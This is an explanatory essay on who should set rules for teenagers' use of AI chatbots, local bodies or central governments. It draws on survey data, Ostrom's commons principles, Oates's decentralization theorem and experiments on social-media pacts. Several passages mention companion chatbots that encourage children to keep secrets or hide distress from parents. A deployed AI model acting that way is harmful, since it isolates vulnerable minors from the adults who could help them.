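# Local or central rules for young people's use of AI: what school phone bans and governance theory show

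## Who sets the rules for young people's use of AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, speech or code on request. Most people encounter it as a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini that answers questions in ordinary language. A companion chatbot is one built or used mainly for conversation, friendship or emotional support. Products such as Character.AI and Nomi are made for this purpose, but teenagers can also confide in a chatbot they use for homework.

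Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, parents, teachers, school districts, legislatures and AI companies have made rules on how children and teenagers may use AI. The rules overlap and sometimes conflict, and no single rule-maker can control every use. Schools have faced a similar problem with mobile phones. Districts and states have also restricted phones, and researchers have had longer to measure the effects of those restrictions.

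### What teenagers do with AI

The newest American figures come from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which reports a survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online. In that survey, 77% of teenagers had used a chatbot or companion in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly. Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026) reports a separate survey of 1,017 teenagers in spring 2026, in which 70% used AI tools for schoolwork.

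Emotional use is harder to measure. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025, found that 12% had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 16% had used one for casual conversation. A year later, NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported a survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental health group. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

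Growth may explain some of that gap, but the wording of the questions probably explains more. According to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), most American teenagers had used an AI companion by the middle of 2025, a few months before Pew got its 16% figure for casual conversation. So most teenagers use AI for schoolwork by any count, but the share who turn to it for comfort depends heavily on how comfort is defined.

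### The rule-makers and their powers

Families control when and where children use devices at home. They can decide whether a child has a phone, which apps go on it and whether it stays in the kitchen overnight. But they can only control the use they know about. In the Pew survey, about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did.

Teachers have a good deal of power over students' use of AI because they control assignments and grades. A teacher can allow AI for ideas but forbid it for drafting, or have students write the essay by hand in class. In the schoolwork survey, 28% of the teenagers said the rules varied a lot from one teacher to another. In States Newsroom's *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble* (2026), the Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester described teachers who felt they had to work out AI entirely on their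 own.

Schools and districts (the local bodies that run public schools in the United States) control the school day, the devices they hand out and the network those devices run on. They also do much of the buying, so a district can insist on terms about student data or on a version for children in its contracts with AI vendors. Vendors do not always meet such terms. Brookings' *3 reasons why ‘going slow to go fast’ is the right approach* (2026) reports that Utah audited the education software its schools used and found that half of the tools did not comply with student data privacy agreements.

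States and provinces can legislate for both schools and companies. For schools, many have chosen to make districts or the schools themselves write the rules. Ohio gave every district until July 2026 to adopt an AI policy and published a model policy, and a new Idaho law requires districts and charter schools to write their own. Education Week's running tally, *Which States Require Schools to Have AI Policies?* (Bushweller, 2025), listed at least 11 states with a comprehensive policy in November 2026.

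National governments have the same powers over a larger territory, and some also buy AI tools for the whole country. Estonia gave students in grades 11 and 12 a special version of ChatGPT, first developed by OpenAI with Estonian education experts to support reasoning instead of giving answers. The US Congress has done little to regulate AI and has left most regulation to the states.

AI companies control the product. They decide what the chatbot will discuss with a child, whether it remembers last week's conversation, whether parents get any controls and how old a user must be. Only their decisions apply wherever a child uses the chatbot. But a company can drop a rule it sets for itself whenever it wants, unless a law or contract requires the company to keep it.

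Political scientists use the term polycentric governance for arrangements like this one, in which several partly independent bodies govern the same matter at different scales.

### Use rules, product rules and access rules

Rules for young people's use of AI differ in what they regulate and whom they address. A use rule sets when, where and for what purposes a young person may use AI, and it addresses the user or the school. Examples include New York City's year-long moratorium on student AI use in its public schools, which began in 2026, and a parent's ban on chatbots after 9 p.m.

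A product rule sets how a company must build, test or sell its product. New York State adopted one in October 2026. As Marc Levy reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), the law bans a dozen features when a companion chatbot talks with someone under 18, including suggesting that it is a real person with emotions and encouraging the child to keep secrets. From January 2027, the state attorney general can sue developers that break the law.

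An access rule sets a minimum age for a product or requires a parent's consent. The companies that make the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13 in their own terms.

The same concern can produce a rule of any of these kinds. A mother who allows half an hour of chatbot time makes a use rule. California's September 2026 package, described by Lecher in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026), also limits chatbot sessions, but it regulates the chatbot, so the company has to comply whether or not a parent is paying attention. Some laws mix the kinds. New York's law sets no minimum age for companion chatbots, but a company cannot switch off features for minors without knowing who is a minor. The law therefore requires providers to use several methods of age assurance, meaning ways of estimating or checking a user's age, and at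 least one must not rely on a government identity document, as LaCasse noted in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

### One student, one chatbot, three places

A 14-year-old might use the same chatbot on a school laptop, a personal phone and the family computer. The table lists what each rule-maker can do about this.

| Rule-maker | School laptop in class | Personal phone | Family computer at home |
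|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Little, unless the school offers an opt-out | House rules, parental controls | House rules, a parent in the room |
| Teacher | Can watch the screen and forbid the tool for a task | Can order the phone away during a lesson | Only through the choice and grading of homework |
| School or district | Can block the chatbot or supply an approved one | Can block it on school wi-fi and restrict phones in school hours | Only through rules on homework |
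| State or national government | Can bind both the school and the company | Can bind the company, and the school during school hours | Can bind the company |
| AI company | Controls what the chatbot does | Controls what the chatbot does | Controls what the chatbot does |

If a school district blocks a chatbot on a student's school laptop, the student can ask the same question on a phone using mobile data. Only an enforced rule about phones would prevent that. In the evening, the student might use the family computer to ask the chatbot about a quarrel with a friend. No school rule applies there, and the parents may not know about the conversation. The only remaining limits are the ones the company has built into its product, including any the law requires.

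This is not unusual. In the schoolwork survey, 44% of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork had run into a block on a school network or device, and 59% of those had used their own device to get around it. That is about a quarter of all teenagers who use AI for schoolwork. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that 83% of AI users aged 13 to 15 used it on a personal device. School computers came second across the whole age range, at 44%, so the district's controls do cover a real share of the use, although that share is the easiest to move elsewhere.

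The bottom row of the table slightly overstates what the companies can do, because a company can apply its rules for minors only to users it recognises as minors. People can use ChatGPT without an account, and OpenAI may then have no way of knowing that a user is 14.

### Local does not mean small

A local rule is set by a family group, classroom, school or school district. A central rule covers a whole state or country and comes from its legislature, ministry or regulator. A local rule can still cover many people who don't know each other, and they may have had no say in it.

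An AI rule for New York City's schools is local by the definition above, yet it binds more students than many national rules could. The city counted 906,200 students in its district schools in 2024–25, excluding charter schools. Finland had 537,000 pupils in primary and lower secondary education in 2025, according to Statistics Finland's *Students and qualifications 2025*. New York's count also includes preschool and upper secondary students, so the comparison is rough.

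New York's parents and teachers also don't control the body that makes the rule. According to Chalkbeat's *Albany budget deal gives Mamdani 2-year mayoral control extension* (2026), the mayor picks the majority of the school board, appoints the head of the school system and sets its policy direction, an arrangement now extended to June 2028. Mayor Zohran Mamdani had campaigned on giving families and educators more power, but backed away from the idea just before taking office. The city does consult the public. Its draft AI guidance drew about 6,500 comments in 2026, and they were one factor in the decision to adopt the moratorium. But commenting gives parents less power than voting on the rule would.

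Central systems can also be more local than they look. Statistics Finland's *Providers of education and educational institutions 2025* counts 837 education providers of all levels and 1,922 comprehensive schools in Finland at the end of 2025. That works out to about 270 pupils per comprehensive school. If a national ministry in such a system left the details of AI use to each school, the real decisions would be made in far smaller communities than any New York City rule covers. Ohio's law is a milder example, a central requirement to make local rules.

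### Rules on paper, and three tests for them

Students may not know about a written rule, or may know it and ignore it. When the schoolwork survey asked teenagers about their school's rules, 33% said they could use AI and understood the rules, 23% said their school banned it and 9% said there seemed to be no rules. The other 35% did not know or did not understand the rules. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026) covers another survey, in which only about a third of students said their school had a schoolwide policy. Some of these students are surely wrong about their schools, but a student who does not know of a policy cannot follow it. A teacher can also keep to a firm and well-understood practice that no one has written down.

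One test for any rule, then, is whether someone can notice a breach, find out who is responsible and do something about it with reasonable effort. The minimum age of 13 does badly on this test. More than a third of American 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion. Michael Robb, presenting Common Sense Media's research on companions, noted that Nomi's terms require users to be 18 but that nothing effectively enforces them. Product rules are easier to enforce because an attorney general needs to watch a few dozen companies rather than millions of phones, though vague wording can weaken that advantage. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, has already asked where New York's law draws the line between ordinary responsiveness and prohibited behaviour.

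Legitimacy is the acceptance of a rule-maker's right to decide, together with the reasons that justify that acceptance. Surveys can measure acceptance, but justifying it takes argument. This is difficult for rules on teenagers, because a 14-year-old cannot vote for the mayor, the legislature or the school board. Adults may still have good grounds to decide, such as a child's safety or a parent's responsibility. But majority support among adults does not show whether students had a fair hearing, and students who think a rule is unfair can use their own phones to get around it.

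The last test is the quality of the evidence that a rule works as intended. The JED Foundation's researchers found that young people who turned to AI in distress were more likely to report poor mental health, but they could not tell which came first. Such a survey can justify concern, but it cannot show that keeping chatbots away from these young people would help them. Showing that would require an experiment, or at least a comparison over time between places that adopted a rule and places that did not.

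Common Sense Media supplies many of the best figures on teenage AI use, and its founder publicly praised New York's law as the strongest of its kind in the country. That praise is a reason to read the group's survey questions closely, but not to discard its surveys. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, carried out the one on schoolwork.

There is little evidence on rules for AI in schools. Justin Reich, who studies digital media at MIT, said that a checklist of the claims in current AI guidance, including moratoriums, would have many ticks under "we're making this up" and few under "we have evidence". He advised lawmakers and districts to admit this and to expect that their current proposals could be out of date in two years.

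## What theory says about local and central rule-making

Because there is so little direct evidence on AI rules, research on older problems is a useful place to start. Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about which level of government should police a street, supply water or look after a forest. They have worked out what a small community needs to govern itself and which problems are too big for it.

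### From city services to shared pastures

Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) argued that many independent decision-makers could work as a system if they took one another into account by competing, signing contracts or taking their conflicts to court. They called this a polycentric political system. In the middle of the twentieth century, many American reformers saw the separate cities, counties and special districts around a large city as a defect and wanted to replace them with a single metropolitan government. The three authors thought the reformers had condemned this arrangement before studying it, and that research was needed to find out whether a particular area worked as a system.

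They also proposed four criteria for the size of a public body. For control, its territory should cover whatever it has to regulate. Pasadena had severe smog but could do little about it, because the smog covered much of southern California. For efficiency, the body should be the size at which a service is cheapest to provide. A machine that paints lines on streets, for example, may cost too much for one small town. For political representation, the people whose interests count in a decision should be the people it affects. Local self-determination leaves the choice to the residents.

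These criteria conflict for AI. A school board that wants chatbots to stop encouraging children to keep secrets is in the same position as Pasadena with smog, because the company is outside its territory. Control therefore favours a large rule-maker, but representation often favours a small one. Vincent Ostrom and colleagues doubted that the whole political community of a city of three million was the right body to plan a local playground, and a rule about AI in one school's art classes seems similarly local.

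Part of their answer was to separate the decision to provide a service from the work of producing it. When Lakewood, California, became a city in 1954, it bought its services from Los Angeles County instead of building its own departments. The county sold policing at a set price per unit, and each unit was a patrol car on continuous duty with its support services. Lakewood could decide how much policing it wanted without running a police force. Similarly, a small school district could buy a safety test of an AI chatbot from a state agency or a university and still decide for itself whether to use the chatbot.

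Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist and Vincent's wife, tested these ideas on American police forces in the 1970s. She and her colleagues found no large, centralised department that did better across several measures than smaller departments serving similar neighbourhoods. But metropolitan areas benefited from having only a few providers of radio communications and crime laboratory work. Small organisations were good at patrolling, which is more like supervising a classroom, while large ones were good at running laboratories, which is more like testing an AI model.

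It is hard to keep people from using common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water, and whatever one person takes is no longer there for anyone else. The standard prediction was that users would ruin such a resource unless a government took charge or someone divided it into private property. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the commons* (1990) described Swiss alpine meadows, Japanese mountain forests, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines where the users had governed themselves for generations.

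### Eight principles and one school's AI rule

The specific rules in these places had little in common, so Ostrom looked for more general features of the institutions that had lasted and identified eight design principles.

A hypothetical example shows what they would require of a school. A secondary school with 600 students lets them use AI to plan an essay and get comments on a draft, as long as they say so. Students may not hand in text that AI wrote, and the school blocks companion chatbots on its laptops.

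| Design principle | An example from the commons | What it would require at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only certain households may draw on a defined resource | The rule names the students, tasks, devices and hours it covers |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with burdens in proportion to benefits | Neighbouring Spanish irrigation systems share water differently because their supplies differ | Programming and language classes have different terms, and the checking does not all fall on the English teachers |
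| A say for most of those affected | Philippine irrigators share water by formulas they devised themselves | Students and teachers take part when the school revises the rule |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Spanish irrigators can dismiss their water guards | Those who check students' work report to the school on how the rule is working |
| Sanctions that start small | Penalties range from an insignificant fine to banishment | A first undisclosed use means a talk and a rewrite, and repeated use costs marks |
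| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Spanish irrigators have had their own water courts for centuries | An accused student can show her drafts to another teacher within days |
| Freedom to organise | Officials accept rules that inshore fishers made for themselves | The district and state let the school set these terms |
| Nested layers, for larger systems | Irrigators organise separately for small canals and for the main works | Class rules fit within a school rule, district contracts and state law |

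A good school can do most of this, but monitoring is the hard part. In an irrigation system where farmers take turns, the next farmer is waiting at the gate for the water and notices if the one before him runs over time, so nobody has to pay an inspector. When a student writes an essay at home at night, no one is there to notice if she breaks the rules on AI.

But how hard it is to monitor a rule depends partly on the rule itself, as Ostrom pointed out, and people who write their own rules can learn to write enforceable ones. The school could move some graded writing into the classroom or ask each student to explain her essay for five minutes. Either would make it easier for the teacher to notice a breach than a rule that simply forbids AI at home would.

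Monitoring also reassures people who already want to comply. Ostrom borrowed the term "quasi-voluntary compliance" from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who had used it to describe taxpayers. Most pay without direct coercion, but only while they believe that others are paying and that cheats risk punishment. Similarly, a student who writes her own essays may start to feel like a fool if she thinks half the class is handing in a chatbot's work.

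Small first penalties work for a related reason. A heavy fine on someone who broke a rule once, under unusual pressure, can cause resentment and make them less willing to comply later. A light fine still shows everyone that someone is watching. In a school, a light penalty also limits the harm when a teacher accuses the wrong student.

Experimental evidence supports giving people a part in making the rules. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues ran a laboratory game in which eight people could invest tokens in a shared resource. The group would earn the most by investing 36 tokens in total, but standard theory predicted that it would invest 64. Groups that could not communicate invested even more than 64. When groups could talk face to face, they invested less and earned more, although nothing bound members to their promises. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines earned the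 most, about 90% of the maximum.

Juan-Camilo Cardenas and two colleagues ran a similar game with Colombian villagers who depended on local forests. In five villages, the players could talk between rounds. In five others, the researchers announced the harvest limit that would have been best for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. Villagers under this rule harvested more than those who could talk. Inspections were rare, so the experiment does not count against a well-enforced central rule. But it should worry a legislature that plans to announce a classroom rule without making anyone responsible for checking compliance.

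Whether the principles hold for schools is less certain. Ostrom called her list "still quite speculative", and she had chosen the successful cases because they had lasted. A later review of more than 100 studies of shared resources found that about two-thirds supported the principles. In 2013, Michael Cox, the biologist David Sloan Wilson and Ostrom extended the principles to other kinds of group. Cox looked at three cases from education. Groups that followed the principles more closely performed better, but the researchers needed extra principles to explain all the differences in performance.

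*A Program for At-Risk High School Students Informed by Evolutionary Science* (Wilson, Kauffman and Purdy, 2011) reports a randomised trial of one of those cases, the Regents Academy in Binghamton, New York, a programme for struggling students in grades 9 and 10. Its students outperformed the comparison group and did about as well on state exams as the city's average high school student, even though the programme kept to the normal school day. But the trial tested the whole programme at once, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from any one principle.

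### Is AI use a commons problem?

The principles are most useful if young people's AI use resembles the use of a pasture or a fishery. It differs in that one student's use of a chatbot does not leave less for the next student, and the company can exclude people by requiring an account or a payment. If the commons comparison applies at all, the shared resource must be something other than the chatbot.

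Trust in grades seems to be a shared resource that students can overuse, much as herders can overgraze a common pasture. Suppose universities take an A from this school as a sign that a student writes well. Each essay that a student secretly leaves to AI makes the sign a little less reliable for everyone, while that student gets the whole benefit of the better mark. The school cannot easily stop anyone from benefiting from that trust.

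Attention in class is also shared. A teacher has limited time, and a student chatting with an AI companion on a laptop can distract everyone in the row behind. But here the people affected can see the cause, and the teacher can deal with it at once.

Peer norms are less like a pasture, because they don't get used up and can sustain themselves once enough people have switched. A student might prefer that nobody used AI for homework, yet use it because everyone else does and she would otherwise spend twice as long for the same mark. Experiments have found a social trap of this kind among students. If the whole class gave up AI for homework, a student who had used it only to keep up would have no reason to go back. Trust in grades is harder to protect, because a student can still gain by cheating after everyone has agreed to stop. A promise among families may therefore be enough to change a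 norm, but protecting trust in grades also requires someone to check that students comply.

The comparison fails for some of the most serious harms. A chatbot that encourages a lonely 14-year-old to hide her distress from her parents harms her even if nobody else at her school uses it. No shared resource is running out, and her classmates could not fix the problem by agreeing on a rule. A different chatbot or an adult who notices her distress would help.

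Schools also lack several things that Ostrom found in all her long-lasting cases. Populations in those cases were stable, people expected their children and grandchildren to use the same land, and they did not differ greatly in wealth, skill or knowledge. Students, by contrast, leave after a few years, and their teachers have power over them. Unlike a fishery, a chatbot also has a distant owner who can redesign it overnight, so a self-governing group that adapts its rule to the chatbot may have to do so again after the next update.

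### The decentralization theorem

Economists have asked what is lost when a central government sets the same policy for places that want different things. In 1972, Wallace Oates gave the classic answer, which he called the decentralization theorem.

Oates considered a public good that each community consumes within its own borders, such as street lighting. He assumed that any given amount costs the same whether the local or the central government provides it. An amount is efficient if nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. If each local government provides the efficient amount for its residents, the result is at least as good as any uniform amount the central government could provide everywhere.

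A simplified version is easy to prove. Let W_i(x) be the welfare of community *i* when it gets amount *x*. Then

Σ max W_i(x) ≥ max Σ W_i(x).

Each community gets the amount that is best for it on the left side, and all of them get the one amount that is best overall on the right. Every community could have chosen that common amount, so the left side can never be smaller. It is larger whenever no single amount is best for everyone.

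This makes the theorem very general, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Local governments must know what their residents want and act on it. One area's policy must not affect people in other areas. Local provision must not cost more than central provision, which is doubtful for AI, since fifty districts that each test the same chatbot pay for fifty tests. And the central government must treat everyone alike. Oates built that uniformity into his definition of centralised choice, and later economists have objected that defining it this way doesn't show that real central governments act uniformly.

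He was largely right about the tendency, however. Wallis and Oates, in *Decentralization in the Public Sector*, observed that central decisions typically provide services at fairly uniform levels, while local ones can suit smaller and more homogeneous groups. Homogeneity matters as much as size. Parents at one school may disagree about AI more than the average parents of two neighbouring towns do. A school rule would then have the same defect as a state rule, because it would apply one policy to people who want different things.

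*Optimal fiscal federalism* describes Oates's approach as a trade-off between the inefficiency of uniform central provision and the inefficiency that spillovers cause under local provision.

### Two towns

Suppose one town, Northfield, wants no AI in its classrooms and another, Southfield, wants 60 minutes a week. Each town's loss is the squared difference between the minutes it gets and the minutes it wants, so missing by 20 minutes is four times as bad as missing by 10. Each minute one town allows also adds *c* to the other's loss, perhaps because their students compete for the same university places or because habits spread between friends.

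If each town decides for itself, Northfield allows 0 minutes and Southfield allows 60. Each town has the rule it wants, so the only loss is the 60*c* that Southfield's 60 minutes impose on Northfield.

Now suppose a state must set the same number of minutes, *m*, for both. The total loss is

m² + (m − 60)² + 2cm.

The loss under a uniform rule is smallest at *m* = 30 − *c*/2, where it equals 1800 + 60*c* − *c*²/2. This is lower than 60*c*, the loss under local choice, only when *c* is greater than 60. But the best uniform rule reaches 0 minutes at *c* = 60 and stays there for any larger *c*, with a loss of 3600. So in this example a uniform rule does better than local choice only when it is a ban.

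A state that could set a different rule for each town would do better. It would keep Northfield at 0 minutes and allow Southfield 60 − *c*/2 minutes, for a total loss of 60*c* − *c*²/4. Beyond *c* = 120, it would ban classroom AI in both towns.

| Cost per minute to the other town, *c* | Loss under local choice | Best uniform rule and its loss | Southfield's minutes under separate central rules, and the total loss |
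|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 minutes, 1800 | 60 minutes, 0 |
| 20 | 1200 | 20 minutes, 2800 | 50 minutes, 1100 |
| 60 | 3600 | 0 minutes, 3600 | 30 minutes, 2700 |
| 100 | 6000 | 0 minutes, 3600 | 10 minutes, 3500 |
| 120 | 7200 | 0 minutes, 3600 | 0 minutes, 3600 |

A state that can set a separate rule for each town does at least as well as local choice, because it can copy what the towns would have chosen. Differences in taste are therefore not enough to make the economic case for local rules, which also requires a central government that either does not know what the towns want or cannot treat them differently.

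The example also shows how much the state needs to know. Suppose it misjudges Southfield's wish by *e* minutes and sets the rule accordingly. Its mistake adds *e*² to the loss, so separate central rules beat local choice only if *e* is smaller than *c*/2. When *c* is 20, the state has to guess Southfield's wish to within 10 minutes. If it thinks the town wants 75 minutes instead of 60, the total loss is 1325, and the towns would have done better on their own. When *c* is 100, the state can be wrong by almost 50 minutes and still improve on local choice. (A large spillover forgives a badly informed government.)

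One of two ways to improve on local choice without separate central rules is for the towns to bargain. At *c* = 20, if Southfield gave up 10 minutes, it would lose 100 and Northfield would gain 200, so any payment from Northfield between those amounts would leave both better off. Vincent Ostrom and colleagues put much of their hope in such agreements, although they are harder to reach among 500 districts than between two.

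The state could instead set an upper limit and let towns be stricter. With a limit of 50 minutes, Northfield would stay at 0 and Southfield would go up to 50. The total loss is 1100, the same as under separate central rules, but the state writes only one rule. This works because the harm comes from extra minutes, so a stricter town harms nobody else. With many towns, a single limit would restrain only the most permissive ones, and the state would still need to know roughly where to set it.

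None of this justifies confidence about *c*. Nobody has measured how much a minute of classroom AI in one town harms the next, and the squared losses are a convenient assumption. Larger spillovers also don't always strengthen the case for centralisation. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (Koethenbuerger, 2008) showed that a larger spillover may shrink the difference in welfare between central and local provision, contrary to the general prediction. The result depends on which arrangement leads to more public spending.

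### Subsidiarity

Subsidiarity is the principle that the lowest level of authority able to do a job adequately should do it. The idea has roots in Catholic social teaching and is now part of European Union law. Where the EU shares power with its member states, it may act only if they cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the proposed action.

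Oates's theorem compares the outcomes of local and central rules, whereas subsidiarity requires the centre to show why a decision cannot be left to a lower level. A ministry that wants to decide when 15-year-olds may use AI in history lessons would have to explain why history teachers cannot decide this themselves. It could easily justify a central inspection of a company's training methods, because a school cannot carry one out.

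Whether rules should be local or central depends on how someone describes the aim. If the aim is for students in one school to learn to write, the school can probably pursue it alone. But no school can ensure that every student in the state learns under the same conditions, so describing the aim that way settles the question in favor of central rules before anyone has looked at the evidence. A central government that invokes equal treatment should therefore say which inequality it wants to remove. Protecting all students equally from a dangerous product is easier to justify than giving them equal time with AI in art class.

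The principle can also let a central government do too little, by giving schools a job without the information or money to do it. Researchers working with Elinor Ostrom found that when governments decentralised forest management from the top down without keeping local officials and users informed, stable forests could start to disappear. A law that orders every district to write an AI policy by a certain date could have the same weakness.

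### Local rules as experiments

Nobody knows which classroom rules work best, and that is an argument for trying several. In 1932 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis described the states as laboratories that could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity*, written a decade after the 1961 article, discussed reforms of city government as political experiments. Oates's *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (1999) listed "laboratory federalism" among the topics of current research.

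When districts set their own AI rules, one can allow AI for drafting while another forbids it. Others can learn from both, and a mistake affects fewer students than a national mistake would. But districts can learn from these differences only if someone records what each school did and measures the same outcomes everywhere. Researchers also have to be able to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the kind of school that chose it. If wealthy districts adopt permissive rules and their students write better, that may be very weak evidence that the rules helped.

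A more basic objection is that each place has a reason to wait for others to experiment. Suppose a proper trial of an AI rule costs a district $200,000 in staff time and testing, and the result is worth $50,000 to each of 40 districts. The districts would gain $2 million in total, but none would run the trial, because it would pay the whole cost and receive only its own $50,000. Even if the result were worth $300,000 to each, every district would prefer that another go first. Superintendents also have a political reason to wait, since they would get the blame for a failed trial but share the credit for a successful one.

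A state can address this without choosing the rule itself. In the example, it could pay $160,000 towards the trial, and a volunteer district would then spend $40,000 to learn something worth $50,000. It could also require common measures, or ask willing districts to start at different times so that researchers have a comparison. Local freedom produces a variety of rules, but a central body may have to pay for the work of learning from them. The usual view of experimentation as a benefit of leaving places alone is therefore misleading.

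### When many rule-makers go wrong

Critics of local control have long worried that a small group can take over a small government. A few determined parents can dominate a school board meeting that hardly anyone else attends, and a software company may find a busy superintendent easier to persuade than a regulator with its own engineers. The communities Ostrom studied had some protection because their members depended on the resource and watched one another closely. Schools may have less of this protection, since many parents do not know what their school's AI rule is.

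Companies can capture central governments too, and winning over a national legislature gets them the rule they want everywhere, whereas under local rule-making they would have to win over each district separately. Whether local or central capture is the greater danger probably depends on the rule. Companies have less at stake in rules about homework, where the main risk is that the loudest parents decide for everyone. A school can reduce that risk by consulting students and inviting parents who do not usually come to meetings. On product safety, a district with no engineers has little means of judging a company's claims.

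Capacity differs greatly from place to place. *The Local Government Boundary Problem in Metropolitan Areas* argues generally that tying powers closely to local boundaries produces spillovers, fiscal disparities and conflicts between localities.

The disparities that *The Local Government Boundary Problem in Metropolitan Areas* describes would also matter for AI. A rich district can hire someone to read vendors' contracts and train its teachers, while a poor one may have to rely on a copied template. In Utah, only a state audit revealed how many school software tools broke their privacy agreements.

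The Lakewood arrangement partly addresses this problem. Small districts can share a testing service, or use one the state runs, and still decide what happens in class. This removes much of their disadvantage in expertise, but it doesn't help a district that cannot afford the approved chatbot or the staff to supervise it. Such a district needs money from a higher level of government.

Overlapping powers also make it hard to know whom to blame. If a student has a harmful conversation with a chatbot on a school laptop, the teacher can blame the district that approved the chatbot, the district can blame the state's guidance, and the state can blame the company. Vincent Ostrom and colleagues saw a similar problem in city government, where officials who wanted to avoid conflict with neighbouring governments often negotiated in secret and kept quiet about their differences.

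Some overlap is useful because one body may catch what another misses. Ostrom found that irrigators watched their guards as well as one another, so one failure did not cause the whole system to fail. The remedy for blame-shifting is to make one named body responsible for each duty, even if several can act. For example, the district might be responsible for which tools are on its laptops, and the company for what its chatbot tells a child.

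The most serious objection to local rules is that AI companies are more powerful than any school district. Districts could negotiate better terms for school products by buying jointly, but their students would still have the consumer version at home. Here the theory of polycentric governance supports a central rule, because the problem extends beyond any local boundary, as Pasadena's smog did.

A central rule can leave some decisions to local bodies. A state can set a minimum standard and let localities exceed it, like the upper limit in the two-town example. It might require every school chatbot to meet certain safety and privacy conditions and let each school decide whether to use one. Similarly, the Dutch agreement on school phones sets a national aim and leaves schools to work out the details. A central law can also override stricter local rules, which lawyers call preemption. Companies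 then face one set of requirements, but a district that finds a new danger has to wait for the centre to respond.

Minimum standards work best when everyone agrees whether stricter or looser rules are safer. That is usually clear for privacy but much less clear for access to AI, where a total ban might protect one student from distraction and take a reading aid away from another who has dyslexia. A state that lets schools be as strict as they like may therefore also need to guarantee some uses that no school can forbid.

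## Experiments on peer pressure, phone removal and AI in class

Economists have measured how social media harms people who stay off it while their friends keep using it. This is similar to the spillovers in the two-town example, which nobody has measured.

### The price of leaving alone

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied that they would accept. This gave students a reason to answer honestly, because a student who overstated her price could miss a payment she would have accepted, and one who understated it could give up the app for less than it was worth to her.

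In an experiment described in a working paper by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), each student first named a price for deactivating the app while everyone else stayed on it. The researchers then promised to carry out a much larger deactivation if two-thirds of the students at a university joined the study. Each student named a new price for leaving when the researchers were also paying the other participants to leave. Finally, each student put a value on requiring every participant, herself included, to deactivate the app. She could ask for compensation or offer to pay for it to happen.

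The researchers gave these average amounts in a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026):

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted when other participants were also being paid to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for all participants to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same amount with non-users included | $43 | $9 |

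The average TikTok user wanted to be paid $55 to leave the app if others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. Among users who wished the app did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok kept using it mainly because they were afraid of missing out.

The Instagram result is weaker than the TikTok one. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the app on campus, so a campus-wide exit would have gone against the wishes of about half of them. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. When asked simply whether they would prefer a world without the app, 57% of Instagram users said yes but only 33% of TikTok users did, which reverses the order of the money amounts. The exact figures for either app therefore deserve little weight, but the gap between leaving alone and leaving together is large for both.

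A father who takes TikTok away from his daughter makes her quit while her friends stay on it, which is harder on her than quitting together with them. He cannot arrange for them all to quit because he has no say over her friends' phones, but a group acting together can. This is the experiment's main argument for a group rule over separate family choices.

The experiment does not show how large a group must be for a shared rule to be useful, because it tested only two cases: students leaving TikTok alone, and students leaving together with the other participants at their university. A dozen close friends might be enough, or even a whole year group might be too few. Students were willing to pay for everyone taking part at their university to leave, even though TikTok would have continued elsewhere, which suggests that a useful group rule does not have to cover a whole country. But all the students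 were at least 18, and a younger teenager's friends may be spread over several schools.

Chatbots probably create less of this pressure. Only 5% of students asked about map apps, which have no social side, would have preferred a world without them. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot alone does not exclude her classmates from anything. Using AI for homework is closer to the TikTok case, but the experiment did not measure how much students lose by avoiding AI while their classmates use it.

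### Parents' pacts

Parents can form a group of this kind without waiting for a school or a legislature. American families who sign the Wait Until 8th pledge promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only when ten families from the same grade and school have signed. In the Irish town of Greystones, parents' associations at eight primary schools agreed in 2023 on a voluntary code to keep smartphones from children until secondary school. Smartphone Free Childhood, a British campaign, runs a similar pact.

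The ten-family threshold serves the same purpose as the two-thirds condition in the experiment. A family that signs early is not bound until enough others have joined, so no family has to act alone.

There seems to be no controlled evaluation of any of these pacts. Signature counts show that parents want them, but families who sign might have waited anyway, so comparing their children with others would reveal little about the pact's effect. A fairer test would take schools where parents are willing to start a pact and randomly choose which begin this year and which begin next year.

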